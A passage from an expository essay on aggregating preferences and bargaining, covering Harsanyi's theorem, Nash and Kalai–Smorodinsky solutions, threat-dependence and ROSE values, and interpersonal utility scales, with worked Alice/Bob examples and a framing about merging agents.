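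Harsanyi replied that Sen's position was equivalent to his own in practice. If both individuals and society follow the axioms, he argued, society should maximise a weighted sum of these utilities, and refusing to call them welfare was an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks this reply misses Sen's point but still defends Harsanyi. Sen believed that we can judge by introspection how large one gain in welfare is compared with another, without considering gambles. Greaves tentatively concludes that the word "well-being" was not that precise before decision theory. Utilitarians could say which of two lives was better, but the meaning of their words did not determine when one improvement was exactly twice another. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to use lotteries to make the idea precise, and the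 disagreement is largely about words. Even so, Greaves grants that the theorem supports only a weighted form of utilitarianism, since it does not show that the weights are equal when welfare is measured on a common scale.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, take a different approach, which does not depend on what "well-being" means. They start with an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare, however we measure it, and suppose that the observer can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that each person's welfare must then be a positive affine transformation of that person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

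The table shows why welfare cannot be the square of utility here. X and Z both have more total welfare than Y, so the observer prefers each to Y. By the independence axiom, the observer must also prefer a coin toss between them to Y. But Alice and Bob both prefer Y to the toss, so the observer must either violate the axioms or overrule a unanimous preference. Fleurbaey and Mongin's general proof requires a continuous range of outcomes in which each person's welfare can vary independently, as it can when people divide up goods.

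Someone on Sen's side can still accept that consequence and say that an observer concerned with welfare should overrule people who are too cautious about their own. So the theorem alone does not refute Sen, but it makes his position harder to combine with respect for unanimity. Alice and Bob need to settle the question only if they want the sum to measure their total welfare. To act as one agent, they can use any weighted sum they both accept.

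### From the frontier to a weighted sum

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group satisfies the axioms. A lemma in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) also yields a weighted sum, but it starts from the Pareto frontier and doesn't need this assumption. The paper considers two parties who jointly build a machine to act for them and have to choose its *policy*, a rule that specifies what it will do after every possible series of observations.

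Critch assumes that the machine can choose between policies at random. Before it does anything else, it can draw a random number and commit itself to one policy with probability p and to another with probability 1 − p. Under this assumption, a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises

w₁·EU₁ + w₂·EU₂

for some weights that are not negative and add up to 1. EU₁ and EU₂ are the two parties' expected utilities.

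To prove this, we can plot each available policy as a point whose coordinates are its two expected utilities. The set of points is convex, because the machine can mix any two policies to reach every point on the straight line between them. We can therefore draw a straight line through any point on the set's upper-right boundary so that the whole set lies on one side of the line. The slope of this line gives the ratio of the weights, and with those weights no point in the set has a higher weighted sum than the chosen boundary point.

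The set for Alice and Bob's original options is a triangle with corners X, Y and Z. A ruler touching the triangle at Y can tilt until it lies along the edge to X, where Bob's weight is 0.8 times Alice's, or along the edge to Z, where his weight is twice hers. At either limit, Y ties with the other corner on that edge and with every mixture of the two, so the weights alone don't select a single policy.

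The result depends on allowing lotteries. Suppose Y gave Alice and Bob only 3 each. If they could choose only between X, Y and Z, Y would still be Pareto optimal, since X is worse for Bob and Z is worse for Alice. But no weights would give Y the highest weighted sum, because Y would have a higher sum than X only if Bob's weight were more than 7/3 of Alice's, and a higher sum than Z only if it were less than 3/5 of Alice's. If they can also toss a coin between X and Z, both prefer the toss to Y, so Y is no longer Pareto optimal.

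### The case for merging

This result provides the best argument that rational agents who merge will become an expected utility maximiser. In Dai's message, two AIs are considering whether to build a third. If the policy they have in mind is not on the frontier, some other policy is better for one of them and no worse for the other, so they have reason to switch. They may bargain over which point on the frontier to choose, but neither gains by choosing a policy below it. Whichever point they choose, an agent that maximises some weighted sum of their utility functions can follow the corresponding policy, so they can build that agent.

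The argument derives the weighted sum from each AI's wish to get as much as it can for itself, so the AIs don't have to accept the independence axiom for groups. It also assumes that they agree on the probabilities, know each other's utility functions and can rely on the new agent to carry out the agreement.

It also concerns a single choice of policy, made in advance for every decision the new agent will face. A group that settles each decision separately might reach the frontier every time and still not behave like one agent. Suppose Alice and Bob first choose Y from X, Y and Z, and then face a second decision between two new options. S gives Alice 7 and Bob 0, while T gives Alice 0 and Bob 2. They choose T, perhaps because it is Bob's turn. Both choices are Pareto optimal on their own. But Y is best only if Bob's weight is at most twice Alice's, and T is best only if it is at least 3.5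 times hers. If their utilities from the two decisions simply add up, both could have done better:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Y, then T | 6 + 0 = 6 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Z, then S | 0 + 7 = 7 | 8 + 0 = 8 |

Each of them lost one unit of utility because they used different weights for the two decisions. If they had planned both decisions together, they would have avoided this loss, and their choices would have fitted a single pair of weights. The argument's practical importance therefore depends on how many of their decisions the members can foresee and settle together.

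### Where the weights come from

Neither result determines which weights Alice and Bob should use. If we triple Bob's utilities, the group chooses Y when Bob's weight is between about 0.27 and 0.67 times Alice's, instead of between 0.8 and 2 times, so it no longer chooses Y with equal weights. The weights have to supply the comparison between Alice and Bob that their utility functions lack.

If the pair already had preferences, we could work out the weights from them. If it were indifferent between X and Z, for example, Bob's weight would have to be 1.25 times Alice's, because 10 = 1.25 × 8. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof, each person's weight depends on how good it is, on the group's scale, for that person to get their best outcome while the other gets their worst. But Alice and Bob are still deciding what the pair should prefer. They would have to judge how good those outcomes are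 for the pair before they could set the weights, and the theorem doesn't determine how they should judge that.

The theorem also allows the pair to ignore one of its members. If the pair adopts Alice's utility function, giving Bob's a weight of zero, it satisfies the axioms and ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever both members do. Critch's lemma also permits this, because it counts a policy as Pareto optimal whenever no other policy is strictly better for both parties. The strictest condition in the table of signs requires Bob's weight to be positive, but the pair would still choose X if his weight were one millionth of Alice's.

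Sen also objected that the weights in Harsanyi's theorem can depend on the utility functions being added, whereas a utilitarian wants to fix them in advance. Mongin showed how to meet this objection. If a single rule covers every possible combination of utility functions and satisfies both Harsanyi's premises and Arrow's condition on irrelevant alternatives, it must use the same weights for every combination. If the rule must also treat members alike, the weights are equal. However, such a rule adds the utilities without rescaling them, so it gives a sensible answer only if they are already in a common unit.

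For groups that grow by merging, Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, require unanimity between subgroups as well as individuals. If two separate subgroups both rank one option at least as high as another, the combined group must too, and it must strictly prefer that option if either subgroup does. If the members' preferences are varied enough, each member must then keep the same weight in every group they join. For example, if Bob's weight is 1.25 times Alice's in a group of just those two, and Carol's is twice Bob's in a group of just those two, then Carol's must be 2.5 times Alice's in any group that includes them both. Without the strict-preference requirement, the group may also rank its members and ignore everyone below the highest rank present.

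Even this result starts from a common scale. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi assume that there is a change that all members regard as an improvement, and they measure every utility function in units of that change. For Alice and Bob, the change could be replacing a coin toss between X and Z with Y, which raises each person's expected utility by 1. They would still have to agree to count that improvement as equal for both of them, and then decide how much weight each should have.

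## How does bargaining choose among efficient outcomes?

Even if Alice and Bob cannot agree on weights, they may know their disagreement point, which is what each gets without a deal. A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one outcome, given the disagreement point and the utilities the members could reach together. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that a deal needs everyone's consent, whereas any member can bring about disagreement alone.

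Measuring gains from the disagreement point removes the arbitrary zeros, but not the arbitrary units. The mathematician John Nash dealt with the units in *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) by multiplying the members' gains instead of adding them. If no deal is worth d₁ to Alice and d₂ to Bob, the pair chooses the outcome that maximises

(EU₁ − d₁) × (EU₂ − d₂)

among those that leave neither of them worse off than no deal. Tripling Bob's numbers triples every product, so the same outcome still has the largest one.

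Suppose failing to reach a deal is worth 0 to each of them. The product of their utilities is then 0 for X, 30 for Y and 0 for Z. No lottery does better than Y. An even mixture of X and Y, for example, gives Alice 8 and Bob 2.5, for a product of 20. The pair therefore chooses Y. If we triple Bob's numbers, the product for Y becomes 90 and the pair still chooses Y, whereas adding the utilities would switch the choice to Z.

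Suppose Alice now has an alternative worth 5 to her if they fail to reach a deal, while Bob would still get 0. Y then gives her a gain of only 1, so the product of their gains at Y falls to 5. A lottery that yields Y with probability t and X otherwise gives Alice a gain of 5 − 4t and Bob a gain of 5t. The product is 25t − 20t², which is largest at t = 0.625. The Nash solution is therefore a 62.5% chance of Y and a 37.5% chance of X, worth 7.5 to Alice and 3.125 to Bob. Alice never uses her alternative, but having it raises her expected utility by 1.5 and lowers Bob's by 1.875.

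Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who own nine objects and have no money. Bill hands over a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack hands over a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, but this doesn't show that Bill did better, since Nash chose the two utility scales arbitrarily. Nash added that if the two could also pay each other, and if each valued money in proportion to its amount, both would make the same profit in money.

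### Why the product?

Many other formulas would also ignore the units. Nash's argument for the product is that no other rule satisfies four axioms, which Kıbrıs states as follows:

- The outcome is Pareto optimal.
- If the set of possible gains would look the same with the members swapped, both gain equally (*symmetry*).
- Rescaling a member's utility function does not change the outcome (*scale invariance*, which is affine invariance applied to bargaining).
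- If some options disappear but the chosen outcome is still possible, and the disagreement point is the same, the members still choose it (*contraction independence*).

Nash defended symmetry as an assumption that the two bargainers are equally skilled. The defence of contraction independence is that two people who would settle on Y from a wide range of bargains should be willing to agree beforehand to ignore some of the other options.

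We can follow the proof with Alice and Bob, taking no deal to be worth 0 to both. If we divide Alice's utilities by 6 and Bob's by 5, Y gives each of them 1, X gives them 1.67 and 0, and Z gives them 0 and 1.6. No feasible outcome can give them a total of more than 2. If one did, Alice and Bob could mix a little of it with Y and raise the product of their utilities above 1, which is impossible because Y already has the largest product.

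So every feasible pair of gains lies on or below the line where the two gains add up to 2. We can enlarge the feasible set to a symmetric one whose upper edge is on this line. In the larger set, Pareto optimality requires a point on the line and symmetry requires equal gains, so the solution must be (1, 1). By contraction independence, the solution is still (1, 1) after we remove the options that Alice and Bob don't have. By scale invariance, it is still Y when we return to the original numbers.

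Much of the literature calls contraction independence "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but that is also the name of a different condition, Arrow's. Arrow's condition concerns changes in the members' preferences, and requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on the members' utilities for those two. Nash's contraction independence concerns the removal of options while preferences stay fixed.

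Ranking outcomes by the product of gains violates Arrow's condition. If reaching no deal is worth 0 to both Alice and Bob, the product is 30 for Y and 20 for the even mixture of X and Y. If reaching no deal is worth 5 to Alice and still 0 to Bob, the product is 5 for Y and 7.5 for the mixture. The ranking reverses, although Alice and Bob value Y and the mixture exactly as before. Nash's rule avoids Sen's theorem because the value of no deal affects every comparison.

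Knowing the disagreement point would not help if the rule could use only the members' rankings. According to Kıbrıs, Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that for two members and infinitely many possible agreements, every such rule either lets one member dictate or always selects disagreement. Nash's rule also depends on the ratios of utility differences, which a von Neumann–Morgenstern function specifies.

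The axioms don't explain why selfish agents would end up at the Nash solution without an arbitrator. Nash thought a model of the negotiation itself should support the axioms, and later economists supplied several. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two people take turns proposing how to divide something until one accepts. Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that as both people become more patient, the division they agree on approaches the Nash solution.

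### The weights implied by a bargain

The rescaling in the proof also answers the question that Harsanyi's theorem left open. Once we measure each member's gain in units of what that member gets from the bargain, the chosen outcome maximises the plain sum as well as the product. In the original units, this means that the bargain maximises a weighted sum in which

weight of a member = 1 ÷ that member's gain

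If Alice and Bob each get 0 without a deal, Alice's weight is 1/6 and Bob's is 1/5. The weighted sums are 1.67 for X, 2 for Y and 1.6 for Z. If we triple Bob's utilities, his gain triples and his weight falls to 1/15, so the group's preferences stay the same. The bargain sets the missing exchange rate between the two utility scales. But Alice and Bob can't use these weights to find the bargain, because they need to know their gains from it to calculate the weights.

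If having no deal is worth 5 to Alice, she gains 2.5 from the deal and Bob gains 3.125, so their weights are 0.4 and 0.32. Bob's weight has fallen from 1.2 to 0.8 times Alice's. A member with a better alternative gains less from the deal and so gets a larger weight.

These weights give X a sum of 0.4 × 10 = 4, and Y a sum of 0.4 × 6 + 0.32 × 5 = 4. A superagent that maximised this sum would be indifferent between X, Y and every lottery over them. It could simply pick X, which leaves Bob with nothing, and it would still be maximising its utility function. The bargain therefore fixes more than the group's utility function does. Alice and Bob must also specify the 62.5% chance of Y, for instance by drawing lots before they build the superagent and giving it weights that favour whichever option wins. (Choosing a lottery because it is strictly better than each of its prizes would conflict with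 expected utility theory, as Peitler (2023) argues in *Rational Bargaining*.)

We can also drop symmetry if the members differ in bargaining power. Some rules that satisfy Nash's other axioms raise each member's gain to a power before multiplying the gains together. If Alice's exponent is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, and failing to reach a deal is worth 0 to both, they choose an 83.3% chance of Y and a 16.7% chance of X. But then someone has to justify the exponents, which is another form of the problem of justifying the weights.

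### Other ideas of a fair bargain

Nash meant the rule to describe what rational bargainers would do. We can also read it as a fairness norm, under which a move along the frontier is justified only if it raises one member's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. If failing to reach a deal is worth 0 to both, moving from Y to X would raise Alice's gain by 67% but eliminate Bob's, and moving from Y to Z would raise Bob's gain by 60% but eliminate Alice's.

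Under the Nash solution, a bargainer generally does better against a more risk-averse opponent. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union, which must agree with the Union on an import tariff between 0 and 1. The country wants a high tariff and the Union wants a low one. If each side's utility is proportional to how far the tariff moves in its favour, the Nash solution is a tariff of 1/2. If the country is more risk-averse, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff, the solution falls to 1/3. This effect gives people a reason to misrepresent their attitude to risk.

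Suppose Alice and Bob each get 0 if they make no deal, and Z is removed from the options. The Nash solution is still Y, as contraction independence requires. But the most Bob can hope for has fallen from 8 to 5, while Alice can still hope for 10. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, describes the standard complaint that removing options can change the balance of bargaining power, and that the axiom prevents the outcome from reflecting this.

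Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975. Their rule chooses the point on the frontier where both members get the same fraction of their greatest possible gain, which is the most each could gain without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. With all three options available, Alice's greatest possible gain is 10 and Bob's is 8. A lottery with a 97.6% chance of Y and a 2.4% chance of X gives each of them 61% of their greatest possible gain. Without Z, the chance of Y falls to 71.4%, and each gets 71.4% of the most they could then gain.

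The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* keeps Nash's other three axioms and replaces contraction independence with *monotonicity*. In its weakest form, monotonicity requires that if new options appear and nobody's greatest possible gain changes, nobody ends up worse off. Nash's rule violates it. Suppose Alice and Bob discover an option V, worth 5 to her and 7 to him. Its product is 35, so the Nash solution moves from Y to V and Alice loses 1, even though Bob's greatest possible gain is still 8. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution becomes a mixture of V and X that gives Alice 6.4 and Bob 5.1, slightly more than each had before.

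If the new option raises the most Bob can hope for, though, Alice may lose under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule too. An option worth 0 to Alice and 16 to Bob would cut her expected utility from 6.1 to 5. Kalai showed in 1977 that if a rule never makes anyone lose when new options appear, and also satisfies symmetry, a weak form of Pareto optimality and indifference to added constants, it must give both members the same gain. Kalai's *proportional solutions* are a slightly wider class, in which the members' gains are in some fixed ratio.

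Equalizing gains requires a common unit of utility, so Kalai's rule drops scale invariance. With the original numbers, it selects an 88.9% chance of Y and an 11.1% chance of Z, which gives Alice and Bob 5.3 each. If we triple Bob's numbers, it selects a 52.6% chance of Y and a 47.4% chance of X. As Kıbrıs notes, the rule uses utility functions as more than representations of preferences. Anyone who applies it must first decide how to compare different people's utilities.

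| Solution | Fairness norm | Nash axiom dropped | No deal worth 0 to both | No deal worth 5 to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Balance percentage gains and losses | None | Y | 62.5% Y, 37.5% X |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of the greatest possible gain | Contraction independence | 97.6% Y, 2.4% X | 58.5% Y, 41.5% X |
| Proportional, with equal gains | Equal gains | Scale invariance | 88.9% Y, 11.1% Z | 55.6% Y, 44.4% X |

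If failing to reach a deal is worth 0 to both Alice and Bob, the three rules choose similar outcomes but imply quite different weights. Bob's weight is 0.8 times Alice's under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, 1.2 times hers under Nash's rule and twice hers under the equal-gains rule. The choice of rule may therefore matter little for the current decision but a great deal for a superagent that keeps using the weights in later ones.

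Nakamura shows that Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's are the two extremes of one family. The family rests on a weaker form of contraction independence, which applies only when all members have the same maximum utility, both before and after the options shrink. Together with standard axioms, including scale invariance, this condition leads to rules that divide each member's gain by that member's greatest possible gain and then take a weighted product, with weights that can differ between outcomes. Nakamura compares this to an arbitrator who consults several experts. Each expert dislikes inequality and judges an outcome by whichever permitted weights give it the lowest score, and the arbitrator accepts the most favourable verdict.

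The result is Nash's rule if only equal weights are permitted, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's if all weights are, because then only the member with the smallest fraction counts. Suppose Z is unavailable, failing to agree is worth 0 to both members, and a single expert may give each member between a third and two thirds of the total weight. The pair then chooses an 83.3% chance of Y, compared with 100% under Nash's rule and 71.4% under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. The weaker axiom therefore doesn't require a choice between the two rules, but somebody still has to decide how much inequality the experts should tolerate.

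### Threats

All these solutions start from the disagreement point, which members may be able to change. Suppose disagreement is worth 0 to both Alice and Bob, and Alice acquires a way of hurting Bob without lowering her own utility. If she can commit herself to using it when they fail to agree, and this makes disagreement worth −5 to him, the Nash solution shifts from Y to a 75% chance of Y and a 25% chance of X. Alice's expected utility rises from 6 to 7 and Bob's falls from 5 to 3.75. If she can make disagreement worth −12.5 to him, the Nash solution is X, which is worth 0 to him. They reach a deal in both cases, so she never has to carry out the threat.

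Nash's 1950 paper assumed that neither member could affect the other's well-being without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) dropped that assumption. Both members first choose threats, which are the actions they will take if they fail to agree, and these threats determine the disagreement point. They then receive the payoffs that the Nash solution gives for that point. Because the outcome is always on the Pareto frontier, a change of threat that raises one member's payoff lowers the other's. Nash proved that this game of choosing threats has an equilibrium and that each member's payoff is the same in every equilibrium.

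A good threat doesn't have to be free. As long as the deal is a mixture of X and Y, Alice's expected utility is

5 + ½ × (d₁ − 0.8 × d₂)

so she benefits from any threat that would cost her less than 0.8 units for each unit it costs Bob. Bob can respond in kind. If each can make no deal worth −5 to the other, the solution is Y again, and they have gained nothing from whatever they spent on acquiring the threats.

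Nash assumed that the members are bound by their threats, but one could object that nobody would carry out a costly threat once talks had failed. In *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, Abreu and Pearce (2007) found that reputation can largely replace this assumption. In their model, two people act and make offers in every period until they sign a binding contract. Each has a small chance of being a stubborn type who follows a fixed strategy whatever the consequences. A rational player can then secure almost the payoff in Nash's threat model by imitating a type who always demands that payoff and carries out Nash's threat while waiting. Without the stubborn types, the theory allows almost any efficient division. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) reaches the same solution by a different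 route, also in long-running games with contracts, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem.

When a group has more than two members, some of them may threaten to make a separate deal. Ray and Vohra (2024) treat such a threat as a limit on which outcomes the whole group can choose, rather than subtracting it from the members' utilities as they do with the disagreement payoffs. They also require that the smaller group could really agree on the deal it threatens, given the threats that still smaller groups could make against it.

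If these models are right about what self-interested agents do, they strengthen the moral objection to bargaining. The philosopher John Rawls denied that giving to people "according to their threat advantage" could be the basis of political justice. In a passage quoted in Otsuka's *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (2025), Rawls says that a fair agreement between free and equal persons must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. Someone who accepts this cannot simply use the existing disagreement point. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* tries to meet the objection within Nash's framework by treating disagreement points as rights, chosen to equalise bargaining power. That may be a good way to design a constitution, but the rights come from a moral theory, and two agents deciding whether to merge may not share one.

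### Separating bargaining from extortion

A more modest aim is to let members benefit from real alternatives without rewarding them for finding new ways to hurt each other. *Unifying Bargaining*, a series of posts by Diffractor on the forum LessWrong, pursues this for games in general. It begins with the *CoCo value* (short for "competition–cooperation"), a solution for games with money. The players maximise their total payoff and split it according to how each would do in a contest where each tries to maximise their own payoff minus the other's. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor points out that under this rule, a player who invents a harm that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500 for not using it.

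Diffractor's first remedy was to restrict what members may threaten. Each member's fallback plan must be their own best response to the other's, so that neither would regret it if talks broke down. Alice would then have no reason to plan to hurt Bob unless doing so benefited her directly. But a game can have many such pairs of plans, and the members would have to bargain over which to use. A reader also objected that an agent that can choose its whole policy in advance may do best to commit to a harsh fallback, which could make the threat credible.

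The later proposal is the *ROSE value*, which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". In a bargain between two members, Alice and Bob, a point on the Pareto frontier is a ROSE point if it is the average of two results. Both results use the welfare weights at that point as an exchange rate, as if the members could transfer utility to each other. In the first, Alice gets the most she could get from any option without pushing Bob below his no-deal utility, and Bob gets whatever remains at that exchange rate. In the second, their roles are reversed.

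The condition holds when each member's weight is inversely proportional to how far they fall short of the most they could get. At Y, Alice falls 4 short of her best and Bob falls 3 short of his, so the weights are 1/4 and 1/3. Y has the highest weighted sum under those weights, so it is a ROSE point. Nash's weights depend on how much each member gains rather than on this shortfall.

Alice's ability to hurt Bob does not affect the ROSE point, because the most she can get from any option is 10 whether no deal is worth 0 or −12.5 to him. Her own payoff from no deal does affect it. If no deal is worth 5 to her, the most Bob can get falls to 5.5, and the ROSE point becomes a 55% chance of Y and a 45% chance of X, which is better for Alice than the Nash solution. ROSE points also give each member at least as much as tossing a coin to decide who gets their favourite outcome.

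But there may be several ROSE points. If Alice and Bob each get a utility of 0 without a deal, an 80% chance of Y with a 20% chance of X is also a ROSE point, and so is an 83.3% chance of Y with a 16.7% chance of Z. Alice prefers the mixture with X and Bob prefers the one with Z, so they still have something to bargain over. Diffractor has not proved that a solution of this kind always exists for games in general when the players cannot pay each other.

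The protection is also incomplete. It works against harm that Alice would inflict whatever Bob did, but she may be able to make the harm conditional, spoiling Bob's actions only when they don't favour her. Bob would still pay her in response to such a threat, but the amount depends on what she stands to gain. If a threat would bring Alice $10 and cost Bob $100, he would pay her about $10.

Even with a perfect defence against threats, the members would have to agree on what counts as a threat. Suppose a baker has a loaf that a customer values at $4, and will throw it away if he doesn't sell it. If we model this as a bargain that needs both people's consent, the ROSE price is $2. If we model it as a game in which the baker acts and the customer can only offer money, the ROSE price is about one cent. Throwing the loaf away does the baker no good, so in that model his refusal to sell it cheaply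 is a threat to destroy something the customer wants.

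## Can a common scale for utility take the place of bargaining?

Bargaining makes the result depend on what each member could do if talks failed, and therefore on who can threaten whom. A common scale for utility seems to avoid this. If one unit of Alice's utility meant the same as one unit of Bob's, they could add their utilities and choose the option with the highest total.

Peitler gives a case in which using a common scale looks clearly sensible. Two people want an indivisible item. One would pay $100 for it and the other $50, so it seems reasonable to give it to the first. But affine invariance discards any information the scale carries, so a rule that satisfies it must treat this case exactly like one in which both would pay $50.

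Caradonna and Raines (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*. They call the members' utilities comparable if there is a common unit, meaning a kind of change that raises everyone's utility by the same amount wherever they start. If everyone values money in proportion to its amount, an extra dollar for each person is such a change. A group must then rank options by the plain sum of its members' utilities if it uses only the comparisons this unit supports, treats its members alike, prefers any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, and ranks any two options by the members' utilities for those two alone. Sen's theorem no longer applies, because one member's utilities can't be rescaled separately from the others'.

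However, the same members can have several common units. If Alice and Bob count the move from a coin toss between X and Z to Y as the same gain for both, their original numbers are already comparable and Y has the highest sum. Now take a lottery with a 45% chance of X and a 55% chance of Z. Replacing it with Y raises Alice's expected utility by 1.5 and Bob's by 0.6. If they instead count this move as the same gain for both, each of Bob's units is worth 2.5 of Alice's. The sums are then 10 for X, 18.5 for Y and 20 for Z, so Z has the highest sum.

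Caradonna and Raines find that Harsanyi's sum, Nash's product and a third rule, relative utilitarianism, all add up comparable utilities and differ only in the unit. Taking logarithms turns Nash's product into a sum, and its unit is a change that multiplies everyone's gain by the same factor. They write that a group needs further economic or normative considerations to choose among the units.

### Imagining oneself as someone else

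Harsanyi thought that people compare utilities all the time, by imagining themselves in one another's position. Anyone who wonders which of two friends would enjoy a spare ticket more is making such a comparison. Harsanyi made the idea precise using what economists call *extended preferences*, which are preferences over pairs of a person and an outcome, such as being Alice when the outcome is X. Being Alice includes having her tastes, so whoever makes the judgement must set their own tastes aside.

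Suppose an onlooker, Dana, has extended preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Dana then has one utility function over all the pairs, which puts Alice and Bob on the same scale. We can find the exchange rate by asking Dana to compare two gambles. In both, a coin toss decides whether Dana will be Alice or Bob, but in one the outcome is X and in the other it is Z. If Dana is indifferent, Alice's loss from changing the outcome from X to Z equals Bob's gain. Ten of Alice's units are then worth eight of Bob's, the sums for X, Y and Z are 10, 12.25 and 10, and Alice and Bob should choose Y.

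Another onlooker, Erik, may think that Bob's gain is twice as large as Alice's loss. Each of Bob's units is then worth 2.5 of Alice's, and the pair should choose Z. Both onlookers satisfy the axioms and respect Alice's and Bob's own preferences. Alice and Bob have extended preferences too, which may also differ.

Harsanyi replied that the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. If Dana and Erik disagree, something must have caused it, such as a difference in upbringing or temperament. Harsanyi thought that once we add all such causes to the description of the lives they are comparing, no source of disagreement is left.

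The philosopher John Broome objected in 1993 that a cause of a preference is not the same as its object. We can include Alice's upbringing in the description of her life, but Dana's upbringing still affects how Dana ranks that life against Bob's. Broome seems right that nothing guarantees that people will agree on such rankings. They may still agree when the difference is large, as in Pearce's case of a child's life against a single toy. Harsanyi's reply also relies on a shared human psychology, which two AIs of different designs may not have.

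A scale in money or goods requires less imagination, but the result can depend on which good is used. Peitler and Schlag prove this with an example, adapted here to fruit. Alice finds a pear as good as three apples, and Bob finds an apple as good as two pears. The two can give either one pear to Alice or two apples to Bob. Measured in apples, Alice's gain is 3 and Bob's is 2, so Alice should get the pear. Measured in pears, Alice's gain is 1 and Bob's is 4, so Bob should get the apples. Economists often defend such totals by arguing that the winner could compensate the loser, but if no compensation is paid, who benefits depends on which fruit was used as the unit.

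### From worst to best

A group that has no way to compare its members can still put them on a common scale by stipulation. *Relative utilitarianism* sets each member's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, then adds the results. In the example, Y wins:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1.225 | 1 |

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) shows that the rule of that name is the only one that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. The main change lets the group's ranking depend on how strongly members prefer one option to another, as well as on which they prefer. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) extends the result to members who disagree about probabilities, and explains the two axioms on which it mainly depends.

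The first axiom is *monotonicity*. If a group is indifferent between two options and a new member joins, the enlarged group adopts the new member's preference between them. Brandl restricts this to cases where differences in belief don't matter. The second axiom replaces Arrow's condition on irrelevant alternatives. An option is *redundant* if some lottery over the others is exactly as good for every member. The axiom requires that preferences about redundant options not affect how the group ranks the rest. Option W from earlier is redundant because both members find it exactly as good as a coin toss between X and Z.

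Brandl's proof shows how these axioms lead to equal weights. With monotonicity and some technical conditions, a member's weight on the 0–1 scale can depend only on that member's own preferences. Adding the second axiom makes the weight the same whatever those preferences are. The weights become equal across members only with a further axiom, that the group must treat members symmetrically.

An option that isn't redundant can still change the result, even if nobody would ever choose it. Suppose Alice and Bob discover an option Q, worth 0 to Alice and −92 to Bob. Bob's utilities now range over 100 units instead of 8, so the differences between X, Y and Z shrink on his normalised scale:

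| | X | Y | Z | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.92 | 1.57 | 1 | 0 |

X, which is Alice's favourite and the worst of the original three options for Bob, now wins. Alice would therefore benefit from adding options that are terrible for Bob.

Peitler and Schlag defend this kind of dependence on context. They borrow an example from Sen, in which someone politely leaves the last apple in a bowl but takes one when there are two. The second apple changes what taking one means. They argue that what counts as a fair compromise can similarly depend on what else is feasible. We could defend the switch to X in the same way, because Q shows that Bob finds X, Y and Z almost equally good compared with how bad things could get. But that supports X only if the distance from Bob's worst option to his best matters no more than the same distance for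 Alice, and he may have more at stake than she does.

They also warn that a planner who could choose a new context for each decision could justify almost anything. They therefore recommend only two versions of the rule, one for bargaining, which scales utilities over the feasible options, and one for public policy, which scales them over all possible options. Both cause problems for a superagent. Under the first, the weights change from one decision to the next, so the members can lose out as Alice and Bob did when they chose Y and then T. Under the second, the members must agree in advance on the worst thing that could happen to each of them.

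Even when everyone's gains are in money, normalising can reverse a decision. Peitler and Schlag consider a monopolist who sells to equal numbers of students and adults. If the law allows different prices, students pay $20 and adults $35; otherwise everyone pays $30. The table gives each group's consumer surplus, which is the most its buyers would have paid minus what they do pay. On the 0–1 scale, 1 is the surplus a group would get if the monopolist sold at cost.

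| | Students | Adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prices, in dollars | 10,000 | 61,250 | 71,250 |
| One price, in dollars | 2,500 | 80,000 | 82,500 |
| Different prices, 0–1 scale | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One price, 0–1 scale | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

A single price gives the higher dollar total, but different prices give the higher normalised total. If adults paid students enough of their own gain, both groups would prefer the single price. Without such payments, someone has to decide whether the right unit is a dollar or a fraction of the possible benefit.

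### Equal spread

The 0–1 scale depends only on each member's best and worst options, while *variance normalisation* uses all the options. It divides each member's utilities by their standard deviation, so that everyone's utilities have the same spread. If we treat X, Y and Z as equally likely, Bob's weight is 1.245 times Alice's, almost the same as the 1.25 that the 0–1 scale gives, and Y wins again.

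If Q is as likely as the others, Bob's weight falls to about a tenth of Alice's and X wins. But if Q has a probability of only one in a thousand, his weight is about 0.92 times hers and Y still wins. Variance normalisation can therefore discount unlikely options, provided the members agree on how unlikely they are.

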